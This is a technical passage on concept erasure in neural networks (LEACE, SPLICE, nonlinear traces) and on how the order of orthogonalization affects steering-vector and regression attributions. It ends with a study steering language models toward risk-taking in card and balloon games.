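Holstege and colleagues tested their method on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They removed gender while protecting the label "professor", and varied how often being male coincided with being a professor. When the two labels agreed 90% of the time, LEACE reduced the squared length of the covariance with "professor" to 0.07 of its original value, and spectral removal reduced it to 0.001. SPLICE kept all of it by design. Classifiers refitted with a penalty on large weights were more accurate after SPLICE, but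 the advantage disappeared as the penalty shrank, consistent with the theorem.

The penalty matters because a classifier needs large weights to use a small signal. At a ratio of 0.001, the part of the covariance outside the kernel has only about 3% of the original length. SPLICE restores the full length by magnifying that part roughly 30 times, along with any noise in the same direction. This lets the classifier use the signal with smaller weights but adds no information.

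On the full dataset, which has 28 professions less closely tied to gender, protecting the second label made little difference. With the original classifier frozen, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.4% under spectral removal, but only to 81.1% under both LEACE and SPLICE. After refitting, the accuracies of the three methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

### Gender within a profession

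Refitting can also bring back some of the effect the removal was meant to eliminate. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier recognized the profession of one gender than the other. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

A likely reason is that linear guardedness applies to men and women overall, not within each profession. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women are professors, and professors' average activation differs from everyone else's by a vector d. If men and women in the same profession had the same average activation, the averages for all men and all women would still differ by 0.8d − 0.2d = 0.6d. To make the overall averages equal while keeping d, an eraser has to shift women by 0.6d relative to men in the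 same profession, and a linear classifier can detect that shift.

He and colleagues proved that when a concept and a task label are associated, linear guardedness cannot hold both overall and within each task class unless the linear signal for the task is gone. They tested 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs with four image models. After LEACE, the removed attribute remained predictable within task classes in all four models, and the difference between overall and within-class test results was larger for more strongly associated pairs. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low linear leakage overall did not ensure low leakage within classes.

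To avoid this, He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that deletes the concept's mean differences within each task class. For gender and profession, it would remove the average difference between men and women in the same profession but leave the information about gender that can be inferred from profession. They tested it on chest X-rays, removing information about whether a chest tube was present while keeping the signal for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. The method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and within each diagnosis the tube was about as hard to detect as after LEACE.

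This remedy changes the kernel, whereas SPLICE changes only the range. It is also the better choice for someone who considers the overlap between gender and profession part of profession. If anything that reveals gender counts as contamination, even a person's profession, then overall erasure is the right choice, though it loses some accuracy.

### Why the range matters in a frozen model

Researchers who want to know how a network behaves without a concept usually cannot refit the readout, because they are studying the one the network already has. If the readout in the two-dimensional example is (1, 0), the output is zero after orthogonal projection, 0.5y after LEACE and 0.75y after SPLICE. The original network ignored y, but its output depends on y after an oblique projection, which replaces the deleted coordinate with a multiple of y.

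Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama language models on prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which was high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They used SPLICE to remove the stereotype score from the last layer while protecting the factual score. They then used a regression to estimate how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

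| Model and score | Original | Spectral removal | LEACE | SPLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods brought the odds ratio for stereotypes close to 1, which means they nearly eliminated the effect. The factual effect was always largest under SPLICE, and significantly larger than under LEACE. But a larger effect isn't necessarily better preserved, because it can overshoot the original value. If preservation means staying close to the original, LEACE did better on both Llama 2 models and SPLICE did better only on Llama 3 8B.

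SPLICE can increase the model's use of the factual score because it preserves a covariance, not the use itself. Suppose that the two scores are standardized and correlate 0.5, and that the log-odds of "he" rise by 1 for each unit of either score. The log-odds then have a covariance of 1.5 with each score. At the last layer the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, so SPLICE makes their covariance with the stereotype score zero and keeps the other at 1.5. The only coefficients that satisfy both conditions are −1 for stereotype and 2 for fact. The factual coefficient doubles because it now accounts for covariance that originally came from stereotypes. This resembles residualizing in regression, where the shared part goes to the predictor that was left intact.

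This may explain why the factual effect rose in both Llama 2 models and why the stereotype odds ratio fell slightly below 1. It doesn't explain the drop in Llama 3 8B. Holstege and colleagues fitted the projections on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others, so the projections may not have fully preserved the covariance in the test set.

The exaggeration is visible in photographs. Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to remove smiling from the raw pixels of CelebA images while protecting glasses, in a sample where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. That could help a classifier for glasses, but an experimenter who wants to know how the original network treats glasses would be testing the network on an exaggerated version of them.

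### Failures in earlier layers

The results are less predictable when the projection comes before the last layer, because later layers transform whatever it leaves. Holstege and colleagues repeated the profession experiment on Llama 2 7B, where the original factual odds ratio was 15.71. Applying the projection to the last nine layers raised the ratio to 78.17 with SPLICE, about five times the original, and to 26.12 with LEACE. Applying it to the last five layers kept the ratio close to the original, at 15.09 with SPLICE and 14.35 with LEACE. So the number of layers can affect the outcome more than the choice between the two methods.

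SPLICE did worse on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The researchers removed the distinction between sentences that match gender stereotypes and those that go against them, and protected the covariance with all 40 professions in the test. At the last layer, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three Llama models. But Llama 2 7B became less accurate as the researchers applied SPLICE to more layers. They suggest that protecting 40 professions at once may be too demanding, and acknowledge that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

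More fundamentally, later layers may not use a direction that covaries with a label, and protecting that direction can distort others that they do use. Holstege and colleagues leave this problem to future work and say they have no theory of when preserving covariance should beat LEACE.

### Nonlinear traces

Linear erasure makes the class means equal but leaves other differences between the classes. Suppose one class always has the value 0, and the other has −1 or 1 equally often. Both have a mean of 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess on squared error or any other convex loss. But a classifier that squares the value can separate them perfectly. And if the network's next layer sets negative values to zero, as many do, the class means become 0 and 0.5, so a linear predictor can again beat a constant guess.

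These traces are large in practice. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to recover concepts after LEACE. On Bias in Bios, the networks predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before erasure and 53.5% by chance. On a set of word vectors, they predicted gender with 96.3% accuracy after erasure, compared with 50% by chance.

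A concept can still influence a model's predictions after linear projection if the model ends with even one nonlinear step. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, studied a classifier that used chest X-ray embeddings to predict fluid around the lungs. Before correction, the coefficient for age's influence on its predictions was 2.237. Removing everything in the embeddings that age, sex and race could linearly explain reduced it to 0.453, which was still highly significant. The classifier turns its score into a probability with a nonlinear function, and a correction that took this function into account reduced the coefficient to about zero.

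A later layer can almost completely restore a linear signal that was erased earlier in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent after the first block of layers. One attention step later, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The recovered signal may have come from nonlinear traces, but it may also have come from individual tokens, because the eraser was fitted to the average of the token activations and did not constrain each token.

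Stronger erasers make the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, not only the mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger combined LEACE with an orthogonal projection trained to do this. Keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy on Bias in Bios to 55.9%, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A newer method, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), seems to preserve more profession accuracy, at 73 to 75%. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier predicted gender with 54 to 57% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender.

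Such tests cover only the classifiers someone has tried. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, because a network could in principle store a concept in something like encrypted form. The drop in profession accuracy is also hard to interpret because gender and profession are correlated. An eraser that hides gender from every classifier must also hide some of what distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon.

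## Removing several directions and the effect of order

Researchers who want separate directions for several related concepts, such as five personality traits, often use Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization. This procedure goes through the vectors in some order, keeping the first unchanged and removing from each later one whatever it shares with those before it. The resulting vectors are at right angles to each other, and researchers usually rescale them to length 1.

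With the earlier vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) and a readout of (1, 0.5), a unit push along either vector raises the output by 1. If a comes first, removing its direction from b leaves (0, 0.8). If b comes first, removing its direction from a leaves (0.64, −0.48). Both remainders have an effect of 0.4, or 0.5 after rescaling to unit length. After rescaling, whichever concept comes first therefore looks twice as important as the other, and nothing in the network determines the order.

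The squares of the rescaled effects are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25 in either order. This sum is the squared length of the readout. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the readout's components along any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane add up to the same total. The order only affects which concept accounts for 80% of it and which accounts for 20%.

In longer lists, the later directions lose more of their effect. If three unit vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.6 and each has an effect of 1 on its own, their rescaled effects are 1, 0.5 and 0.34 in order of position. Five traits have 120 possible orders, but the result for each trait depends only on which traits come before it, not on their order.

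### The same problem in regression

A Penn State online statistics lesson uses data on the blood pressure of 20 people. Weight and body surface area have a correlation of 0.875, and both predict blood pressure well. The table shows how much of the total variation (a sum of squares of 560) each explains when it enters the regression first, and how much it adds when it enters second.

| Predictor | Entered first | Entered second |
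| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 505.5 | 88.4 |
| Body surface area | 419.9 | 2.8 |

Statisticians call these sequential sums of squares. They add up to 508.3 in either order, but body surface area explains 75% of the variation when it comes first and 0.5% when it comes second. The calculation is the same as in the example with a and b, with blood pressure as the readout and the sums of squares as the squared effects. The regression coefficients don't depend on the order, because each one is calculated as if its predictor came last.

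Brain researchers have run into this problem because of their software. In functional MRI, they model the brain's signal with regressors that describe when events happened and how strong they were. *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models* (Mumford, Poline and Poldrack, 2015) simulated 20 people who saw a stimulus and received feedback soon afterwards. The true response was 1 for the stimulus and 2 for the feedback. Orthogonalizing the feedback regressor against the stimulus regressor changed only the stimulus estimate, as residualizing always does. That estimate rose to about 3 and became more precise, so the wrong value looked more significant.

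Up to version 8, the analysis program SPM automatically orthogonalized properties that vary between trials, such as reaction time and stimulus intensity. Each property lost what it shared with those listed before it, so the results depended on the order in which researchers entered them. Mumford and colleagues suggest running the model twice, with a different property last each time, and using only the estimate for that last property. They also warn against orthogonalizing head movement against the task, because the model then attributes signal produced by movement to the task. The equivalent mistake with concept directions is to project the target direction out of the nuisance direction and leave the target unchanged.

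They consider orthogonalization rarely warranted, but give one clear case for it. If a regression includes people's ages, its constant term is the predicted brain response at age zero. Subtracting the average age from each person's age, which orthogonalizes age against the constant, turns the constant into the group's average response. The shared part clearly belongs with the constant in this case, because the researcher wants the constant to describe the whole group. Leaving out a correlated regressor is not a safe alternative. Mumford, Demidenko and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended bias in the pursuit of collinearity solutions in fMRI analysis*, found that omitting parts of a task from the model can bias the other estimates.

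### Order among the concepts to remove

Order matters among target concepts because each of them needs a result of its own. It does not have to matter among nuisances, because a researcher only wants them gone. If the columns of N are the nuisance directions, then

v − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀv

removes everything in v that lies in their joint span. Rearranging the columns doesn't change the span, so it doesn't change the result. In practice, researchers often apply Gram-Schmidt to the nuisances first and then subtract the target's component along each of the resulting perpendicular vectors, as Kocielnik and colleagues did. The order changes those vectors but not the space they span.

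Subtracting the original, overlapping nuisance directions one after another is a mistake, because the second subtraction can put back some of the first nuisance. Suppose the nuisances are a and b from above and the target is (1, 1). The target lies in their plane, so removing both jointly leaves zero. Removing a first gives (0, 1), and removing b from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which is at right angles to b but has a component of −0.48 along a. Removing b first and then a gives (0, −0.12).

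Repeating the two subtractions gets closer to the right answer. Each further round shrinks the remaining nuisance component to 36% of its length, the square of the cosine between the two nuisance directions. With a cosine of 0.95, each round would shrink it only to 90%. Removing both directions jointly is simpler and gives the exact result.

Joint removal has its own risk when two nuisance directions are nearly the same, because it can delete an unrelated concept. Let l be the true direction for text length and t the direction for politeness, with l and t orthogonal. Suppose a researcher has two estimates of length, l and 0.98l + 0.2t, and removes both to be safe. Their difference lies almost entirely along t, so their span contains t, and joint removal deletes politeness completely. Removing either estimate alone would have removed at most 4% of it. Before removing several versions of a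 concept, it helps to check how much of each direction remains after projecting out the others. A very short remainder may be mostly error, but projection will still delete its whole direction.

### Why linear guardedness survives later removals

Erasing a second concept with a linear map cannot undo linear guardedness for the first, even though a later subtraction can restore a component along an earlier direction. Once every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with a label, so does every weighted sum of those coordinates, and a linear map only computes weighted sums. In symbols, if P is the first erasure and s is the covariance between the original activations and the label, then Ps = 0 implies QPs = 0 for any later linear map Q.

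The same two vectors show how this differs from being at right angles. Let (1, 0) be the covariance of the activations (x, y) with gender, and (0.6, 0.8) their covariance with age. Projecting out the first vector and then the second turns (x, y) into (−0.48y, 0.36y). This output depends only on y, which has zero covariance with gender and 0.8 with age. Gender has therefore been removed and age remains, even though the output has a component along the gender vector and none along the age vector.

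Information about age remained because its vector was computed before the first projection. After that projection, the covariance with age is (0, 0.8), so that is the vector to project out next. Refitting each eraser on the output of the previous one guards both concepts. With LEACE, either order also gives the same result as erasing both labels at once, apart from sampling error. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, likewise describe LEACE as independent of order and INLP as dependent on it.

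A nonlinear layer between the two erasers can still bring the first concept back, as one can after a single erasure, so the researcher has to test for that concept after the last step.

### Letting causes decide the order

For target concepts, the best reason to prefer one order is knowing which concept causes which. The cause should come first and keep the shared part, leaving its consequence with the rest. In the earlier example where compliance exactly matched friendliness, friendliness should come first if it is the confounder, which correctly leaves politeness with no effect. If friendliness is the mediator, politeness should come first and keep its total effect of 0.6.

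If two directions overlap because of a third concept, neither order is right. The directions for beards and neckties overlap because both are associated with men, so the solution is to add a direction for "man" and put it first.

When nobody knows the causes, the order is only a convention. *Gram-Schmidt correlation bookkeeping for weighted FBET-type frameworks* (2026), which separates short-range from long-range correlations in measurements, recommends declaring the order and checking whether the results hold when it is reversed. In the example with a and b, reversing the order would change which concept looks more important, so any claim about their relative importance would fail this check.

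An arbitrary order does less harm when the aim is to control a model rather than to explain it. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train a probe for each personality trait in turn, using activations shifted by random amounts along the earlier traits' vectors. Each new probe becomes insensitive to those shifts, which makes its direction nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. They steered Llama-3-8B toward extraversion and neuroticism and away from agreeableness. The table gives trait scores from 1 to 5 and perplexity, which is higher when the text is less fluent.

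| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequence clearly worked better for producing this combination of traits. But each probe adapts only to the ones before it, so the vectors are a poor measure of how much each trait contributes to a behaviour.

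### Treating the concepts alike

Symmetric orthogonalization, also called Löwdin orthogonalization, avoids having an order by adjusting all the vectors at once. Let the columns of S be the original vectors and let G = SᵀS contain their inner products. The new vectors are the columns of

E = SG^(−1/2)

*LOCU* (2026), which uses this formula to combine overlapping updates in training, notes that the formula gives no column priority. It turns a and b each 18 degrees away from the other, which widens the angle between them from 53 to 90 degrees. The resulting vectors are (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), and each has an effect of 0.79 with the readout (1, 0.5). The squared effects still add up to 1.25 but are now split equally.

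An equal split is not always correct. Suppose the readout is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to b, so moving along b doesn't change the output. Symmetric orthogonalization turns the vector for b away from a by subtracting a multiple of a. The new vector has an effect of −0.32, so a concept that had no influence on the output now appears to reduce it.

Bhandari and colleagues compared the two methods on steering vectors for five personality traits in Llama-3-8B. They measured how much a trait's score on a five-point scale differed between steering toward the trait and steering away from it. With symmetric orthogonalization, steering changed the intended trait by 2.9 to 3.7 points, about the same as with the original vectors (2.9 to 3.3). With Gram-Schmidt, steering toward conscientiousness and extraversion lowered them by 3.0 and 3.1 points. They conclude that the order in which the vectors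 were orthogonalized had destroyed the meaning of the traits.

A sign error seems more likely. A Gram-Schmidt remainder never points against its original vector, because their inner product is the squared length of the remainder. The first vector is left unchanged, so it should retain 100% of its signal. But the reported retention for the five Gram-Schmidt vectors ranges from −1.00 to 0.63, so none was at 1.00 and at least one was exactly reversed. The experiment used QR factorization, which reproduces Gram-Schmidt only up to sign, according to the paper on correlation bookkeeping. Checking that each new vector has a positive inner product with the original would catch this error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much harm order does.

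Another way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This gives the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members. In the blood pressure data, weight explains 505.5 when it comes first and 88.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 297.0. The value for body surface area is 211.3, and the two add up to 508.3. Five predictors have 120 possible orders, but averaging over them requires only 31 different regressions.

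Symmetric orthogonalization of the same two predictors, once standardized, would attribute about 343 to weight and about 166 to body surface area. Both methods treat the predictors alike and divide the full 508.3, but they give different splits, so treating the predictors alike isn't enough to determine how to divide the shared part.

Averaging can also give an answer that is wrong under every causal assumption. In the earlier example, politeness alone explains 36% of the variance in compliance but adds nothing once friendliness is in the regression, so its Shapley value is 18%. Yet politeness is responsible for none of the variance if friendliness is a confounder, and for 36% if it is a mediator.

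It is often better not to divide the shared part. The table compares the treatments for a and b with the readout (1, 0.5), after rescaling every vector to length 1.

| Treatment | Effect of a | Effect of b | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gram-Schmidt, a first | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Gram-Schmidt, b first | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Symmetric | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| Each projected out of the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

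The sum counts the shared part twice if the vectors are left unchanged, and omits it if each vector is projected out of the other. Reporting both rows shows readers how much is unique to each concept and how much is shared, without assigning the shared part to either concept.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* keeps the original vectors and uses them as coordinate axes. For example, the activation (2, 1) equals 1.25a + 1.25b. A researcher can set the amount of a without changing the amount of b, and can make the two changes in either order. Raising the amount of a by 1 still adds the whole vector a, with whatever side effects it has. When Llama 2 7B Chat was steered away from sycophancy and toward warmth with ordinary addition, it preferred the warm answer to 30% of questions. With the new coordinates this rose to 42 or 43%, and sycophancy was 51.5% in each case.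 The model had preferred the warm answer 61.5% of the time before any steering, so reducing sycophancy still reduced warmth considerably.

### A joint penalty on overlap

Erogullari and colleagues fit the directions jointly, adding a penalty on overlap to the usual fitting error, so their method has no fixed order either. They can give chosen pairs of concepts a larger weight so that the penalty acts mainly on those that need separating.

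Average detectability across the 40 attributes in the CelebA photographs hardly changed, but it did change for individual attributes. Detectability here is how often a random picture with the attribute scored higher than a random picture without it. "Pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" barely changed. The two large groups of overlapping attributes, one associated with men and the other with women, each had both gains and losses. A weak penalty slightly raised the average, and a very strong one lowered it drastically.

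So the penalty has no order, but it still moves some concepts' directions more than others, partly because of how the fitting error is calculated. For a yes-or-no attribute found in a fraction p of the pictures, moving its direction adds error in proportion to p(1 − p). Moving a direction by a given distance therefore adds about five times as much error for an attribute found in half the pictures as for one found in 5% of them. Other things equal, the rarer attribute's direction will move further, although rarity has nothing to do with which concept the shared part belongs to.

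In a further experiment with a known right answer, the researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognize blond hair. The network learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the mean difference for the timestamp would contain 0.4 times the vector for the box.

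They then projected the timestamp direction out of the activations and tested the network on two sets of pictures, one with timestamps on every picture and one with none. Removing the original direction improved accuracy slightly on the first set but lowered it significantly on the second. When they instead removed the direction trained under the penalty, the network did well on both. Maps of which pixels mattered to each direction were consistent with these results: the original direction responded to the box as well as the timestamp, while the new one responded mainly to the timestamp.

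Right angles were a reasonable goal in this experiment because the researchers had added the timestamps and boxes themselves and knew that neither was part of the other. Much of the benefit may have come from applying the penalty to timestamps and blond hair as well. Timestamps were 80 times as common on images of blond people, so the original timestamp direction probably contained some of the blond hair direction, which the network needed for its task. The penalty's effect on "smiling" and "high cheekbones" is less clear, since smiling raises the cheeks.

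### A comparison on news narratives

Anglade, Lehalle and Massy (2026), in *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance*, compared several kinds of orthogonalization on text embeddings. To measure how strongly news articles express each of 12 narratives, such as the claim that extreme heat is forcing governments into emergency action, they compared the articles' embeddings with the embedding of a short description of each narrative. But the embeddings of any two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, even when the topics were unrelated, partly because all the descriptions were English sentences in a journalistic style.

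Gram-Schmidt did badly on vectors this similar. The narrative about extreme heat came first, so Gram-Schmidt left its vector unchanged. That vector was closer to the description of a conflict in the Middle East than the conflict's own vector was. This is expected if all the cosines are 0.93, because the first vector then has a cosine of 0.93 with every other description. After orthogonalization, the second vector has a cosine of only 0.37 with its own description, and the twelfth has 0.28. Symmetric orthogonalization would give every vector a cosine of 0.52 with its own description.

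Symmetric orthogonalization minimizes the total squared distance between the new vectors and the old ones, so it can move one vector a long way to keep the others close to their originals. Anglade and colleagues instead search for perpendicular vectors that make the worst match between a new vector and its original as good as possible. The two methods give the same result if the cosine is equal for every pair of original vectors, so the choice matters only when some narratives overlap more than others.

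They tested their vectors on about 61,000 HuffPost articles from 2012 to 2018, using 12 new narratives, three for each of four sections of the site. With the original vectors, sudden changes in the narratives tended to fall on the same dates. The average overlap between two narratives' sets of dates was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical sets, and orthogonalization reduced it to 0.25. For example, every narrative showed a jump in July 2017 with the original vectors. After orthogonalization, the jump appeared almost only in the narrative about pressure on the welfare state, which fits the attempts that year to repeal the Affordable Care Act.

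They also checked whether each narrative matched articles in its own section better than articles elsewhere. Seven of the original vectors did, compared with all 12 of the new ones. However, two of the three narratives about parenting became less specific to the parenting section. For "the overwhelmed modern parent", the difference between its match with parenting articles and its match with other articles fell from 0.025 to 0.012. This is probably because all three narratives are about parenting, so removing what they shared removed some of the topic. Removing the shared part helped with most narratives, but the tests compared the new vectors only with the original ones, so they don't show that the new method is better than Gram-Schmidt or symmetric orthogonalization.

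Anglade and colleagues stress that each vector depends on the whole collection. Adding or rewriting one narrative changes the vectors for all the others, and a collection should not contain two descriptions of the same narrative. Every method that treats concepts alike has this dependence. In the example with cosines of 0.6 and effects of 1, symmetric orthogonalization gives each concept an effect of 0.79 if there are two concepts and 0.67 if there are three. A researcher no longer has to choose an order, but the result for each concept still depends on which others are included.

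### What would justify right angles

When directions are at right angles, the effects of removing them are easy to add up, but the right angles are not evidence about how the concepts are related. Any set of directions is at right angles in suitable coordinates, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. The coordinates that turn warmth and sycophancy into separate axes are one example, and a similar change of coordinates would separate politeness and courtesy, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

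If related concepts overlap inside the network, making their directions perpendicular can weaken them without making their effects independent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that strictly perpendicular trait directions steered substantially less well, and suggested that some traits rely on shared meaning that the model needs for coherent text. Bhandari and colleagues found little loss of strength, but the side effects remained. In Llama-3-8B, steering toward openness rather than away from it lowered neuroticism by 3.5 points with the original vectors and by 3.0 with perpendicular ones, while openness itself rose by 2.9. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) projected the direction for an untargeted behaviour out of a steering vector at every layer, but the vector could still induce that behaviour.

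The readout formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a is the direction for friendliness, b is the direction for politeness, and the model's expressed friendliness has the readout (1, 0.5). What remains of b after projecting out a is (0, 0.8), which still raises expressed friendliness by 0.4. A push has to be at right angles to the readout to leave expressed friendliness unchanged. Projecting the readout out of b gives (−0.2, 0.4), which has no first-order effect on expressed friendliness. This projection has a clear justification, but finding the readout requires measuring how the network responds to a push.

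## Steering with what remains after projection

To find out what a remainder does, a researcher can steer with it and compare the result with the effect of the original vector. Retention is the fraction of the effect that survives. If v is the original vector, s the shared component and r the readout, then for a small push

retention = r · (v − s) / (r · v) = 1 − (r · s) / (r · v)

Retention is 100% if the shared component s has no effect, zero if it produces the whole effect, and negative if s alone has a larger effect than the original vector v. Steering with s alone is a useful check because it should produce exactly the effect that projection removed. If the effects of s and the remainder don't add up to the effect of v, the output is not responding linearly at that steering strength, and retention will depend on the strength used.

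Steering strongly with any vector changes the output somewhat, so the measurements need a baseline. Kocielnik and colleagues steer with each vector forwards and backwards and take the difference between the results, which cancels anything that shifts both equally. They then compare this difference with what random vectors produce. If the original vector does no better than random ones, its retention is one noisy number divided by another. Some of their vectors had almost no effect before projection, and the computed retentions included −3.88, −8.85 and −12.54. The remainder needs its own comparison with random vectors, because 30% of a large effect can be easier to distinguish from chance than 70% of a small one.

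### Two ways to misread the result

For the earlier example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), projecting b out of a leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. The table shows its effect on two readouts.

| Readout | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of the remainder | Remainder rescaled to length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.6 |

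With the readout (1, 0), b affects the output only through the part it shares with a. Projecting a out of b shows this, because the remainder, (0, 0.8), has no effect. Projecting b out of a leaves a with 64% of its effect, and a researcher who ran only this projection might wrongly conclude that the other 36% belonged to b.

With the readout (0, 1), steering with a has no effect, but steering with what remains of a after projecting out b lowers the output by 0.48. This happens because the projection subtracts 0.6b, and b raises the output. The result could look like an effect that the overlap had been masking, as in the regression examples of suppression. The new effect is an artifact if the network's own direction for the concept is (1, 0), but real if (1, 0) was a contaminated estimate and the true direction is the remainder, and the numbers are the same in both cases. Retention is also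 undefined here because the original effect is zero, so it is safer to report the effects themselves as well as their ratio.

The last two columns measure different things. The effect without rescaling is how much of the original vector's effect came from the remainder. The rescaled effect is what a vector of standard length does in the remainder's direction. For the readout (1, 0), the loss is 36% without rescaling and 20% with it, so a report should give both.

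### How much loss to expect

A common control is to project out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This is a weak control for a steering vector, because removing almost any set of related concepts will damage the vector more. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average k/d of a vector's squared length. Removing 12 random directions from a vector with 4,096 entries therefore shortens it by about 0.15%, which will hardly change its effect.

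A stricter comparison uses random directions that overlap with the original vector v as much as the removed direction did. If a direction has cosine c with v and is otherwise random, projecting it out removes a fraction c² of v and subtracts some of the random part, which has no effect on average. The expected retention is therefore 1 − c², which is the squared length of the remainder if v has length 1. If the remainder is then rescaled to length 1, the expected retention is √(1 − c²), its length before rescaling.

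For a and b, the expected retention is 1 − 0.36 = 64%, exactly what a retained with the readout (1, 0). Projecting out any direction with a cosine of 0.6 to a would cause the same 36% loss on average, even if the rest of that direction were unrelated to the output. Only retention well below the remainder's squared length suggests that the shared component was more effective than its size would predict.

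### Steering models to take risks

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues applied such tests to risk-taking in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They wanted to know whether one internal direction changes both a model's behavior and its self-reports.

The behavioural tests were two games that psychologists use with people. In the card task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. The model had to choose in advance how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump. Its score was the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum.

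The self-reports came from two questionnaires. One has 44 items about general personality and never mentions risk. The other asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race.

The steering vectors came from nine methods, which fall into four families. The table gives each family's median effect, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. An effect counted as real if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

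| Family | What the vector contrasts | Behaviour | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions (2 methods) | Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Own choices (2 methods) | Game situations in which the model itself chose high or low numbers | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions (3 methods) | Descriptions of risk-loving and cautious people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
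| Personality profiles (2 methods) | Traits that go with risk-taking in people, with no mention of risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played, while vectors from the models' own choices did the reverse. Only vectors from the task instructions affected both, so they were the best candidate for representing a general willingness to take risks.

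### Removing the shortcuts

The task instructions might have worked for a simpler reason, since a model could obey one of them, "Flip as many cards as possible", without any attitude to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve shortcut directions from pairs of texts that differ in a surface feature. Seven concerned the games. Of these, one contrasted "always turn over many cards" with "few cards", and another contrasted choosing large and small numbers in answer to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. A third contrasted statements about having counted 47 books or 2, and a fourth varied card-game vocabulary while keeping the count fixed. The other five concerned features of questionnaires, such as the format of the rating scale or agreement with the items.

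Removing a direction is a useful test only if that direction can change the outcome, so they also steered with each shortcut direction alone. The "many cards" direction raised the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the command to take maximum risks. The "many pumps" direction raised the balloon score by 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the command. The direction for card vocabulary had no more effect than random vectors.

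Projecting out all twelve shortcuts left the task-instruction vectors with 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18 to 47%) and the own-choice vectors with 74% (69 to 80%). Removing only the two quantity directions reduced the task-instruction vectors' effect to 43% of its original size, while removing the rating format or the card vocabulary left it at about 100%. Removing the rating format or the card vocabulary is a better control than removing random subspaces, because it uses real directions estimated in the same way.

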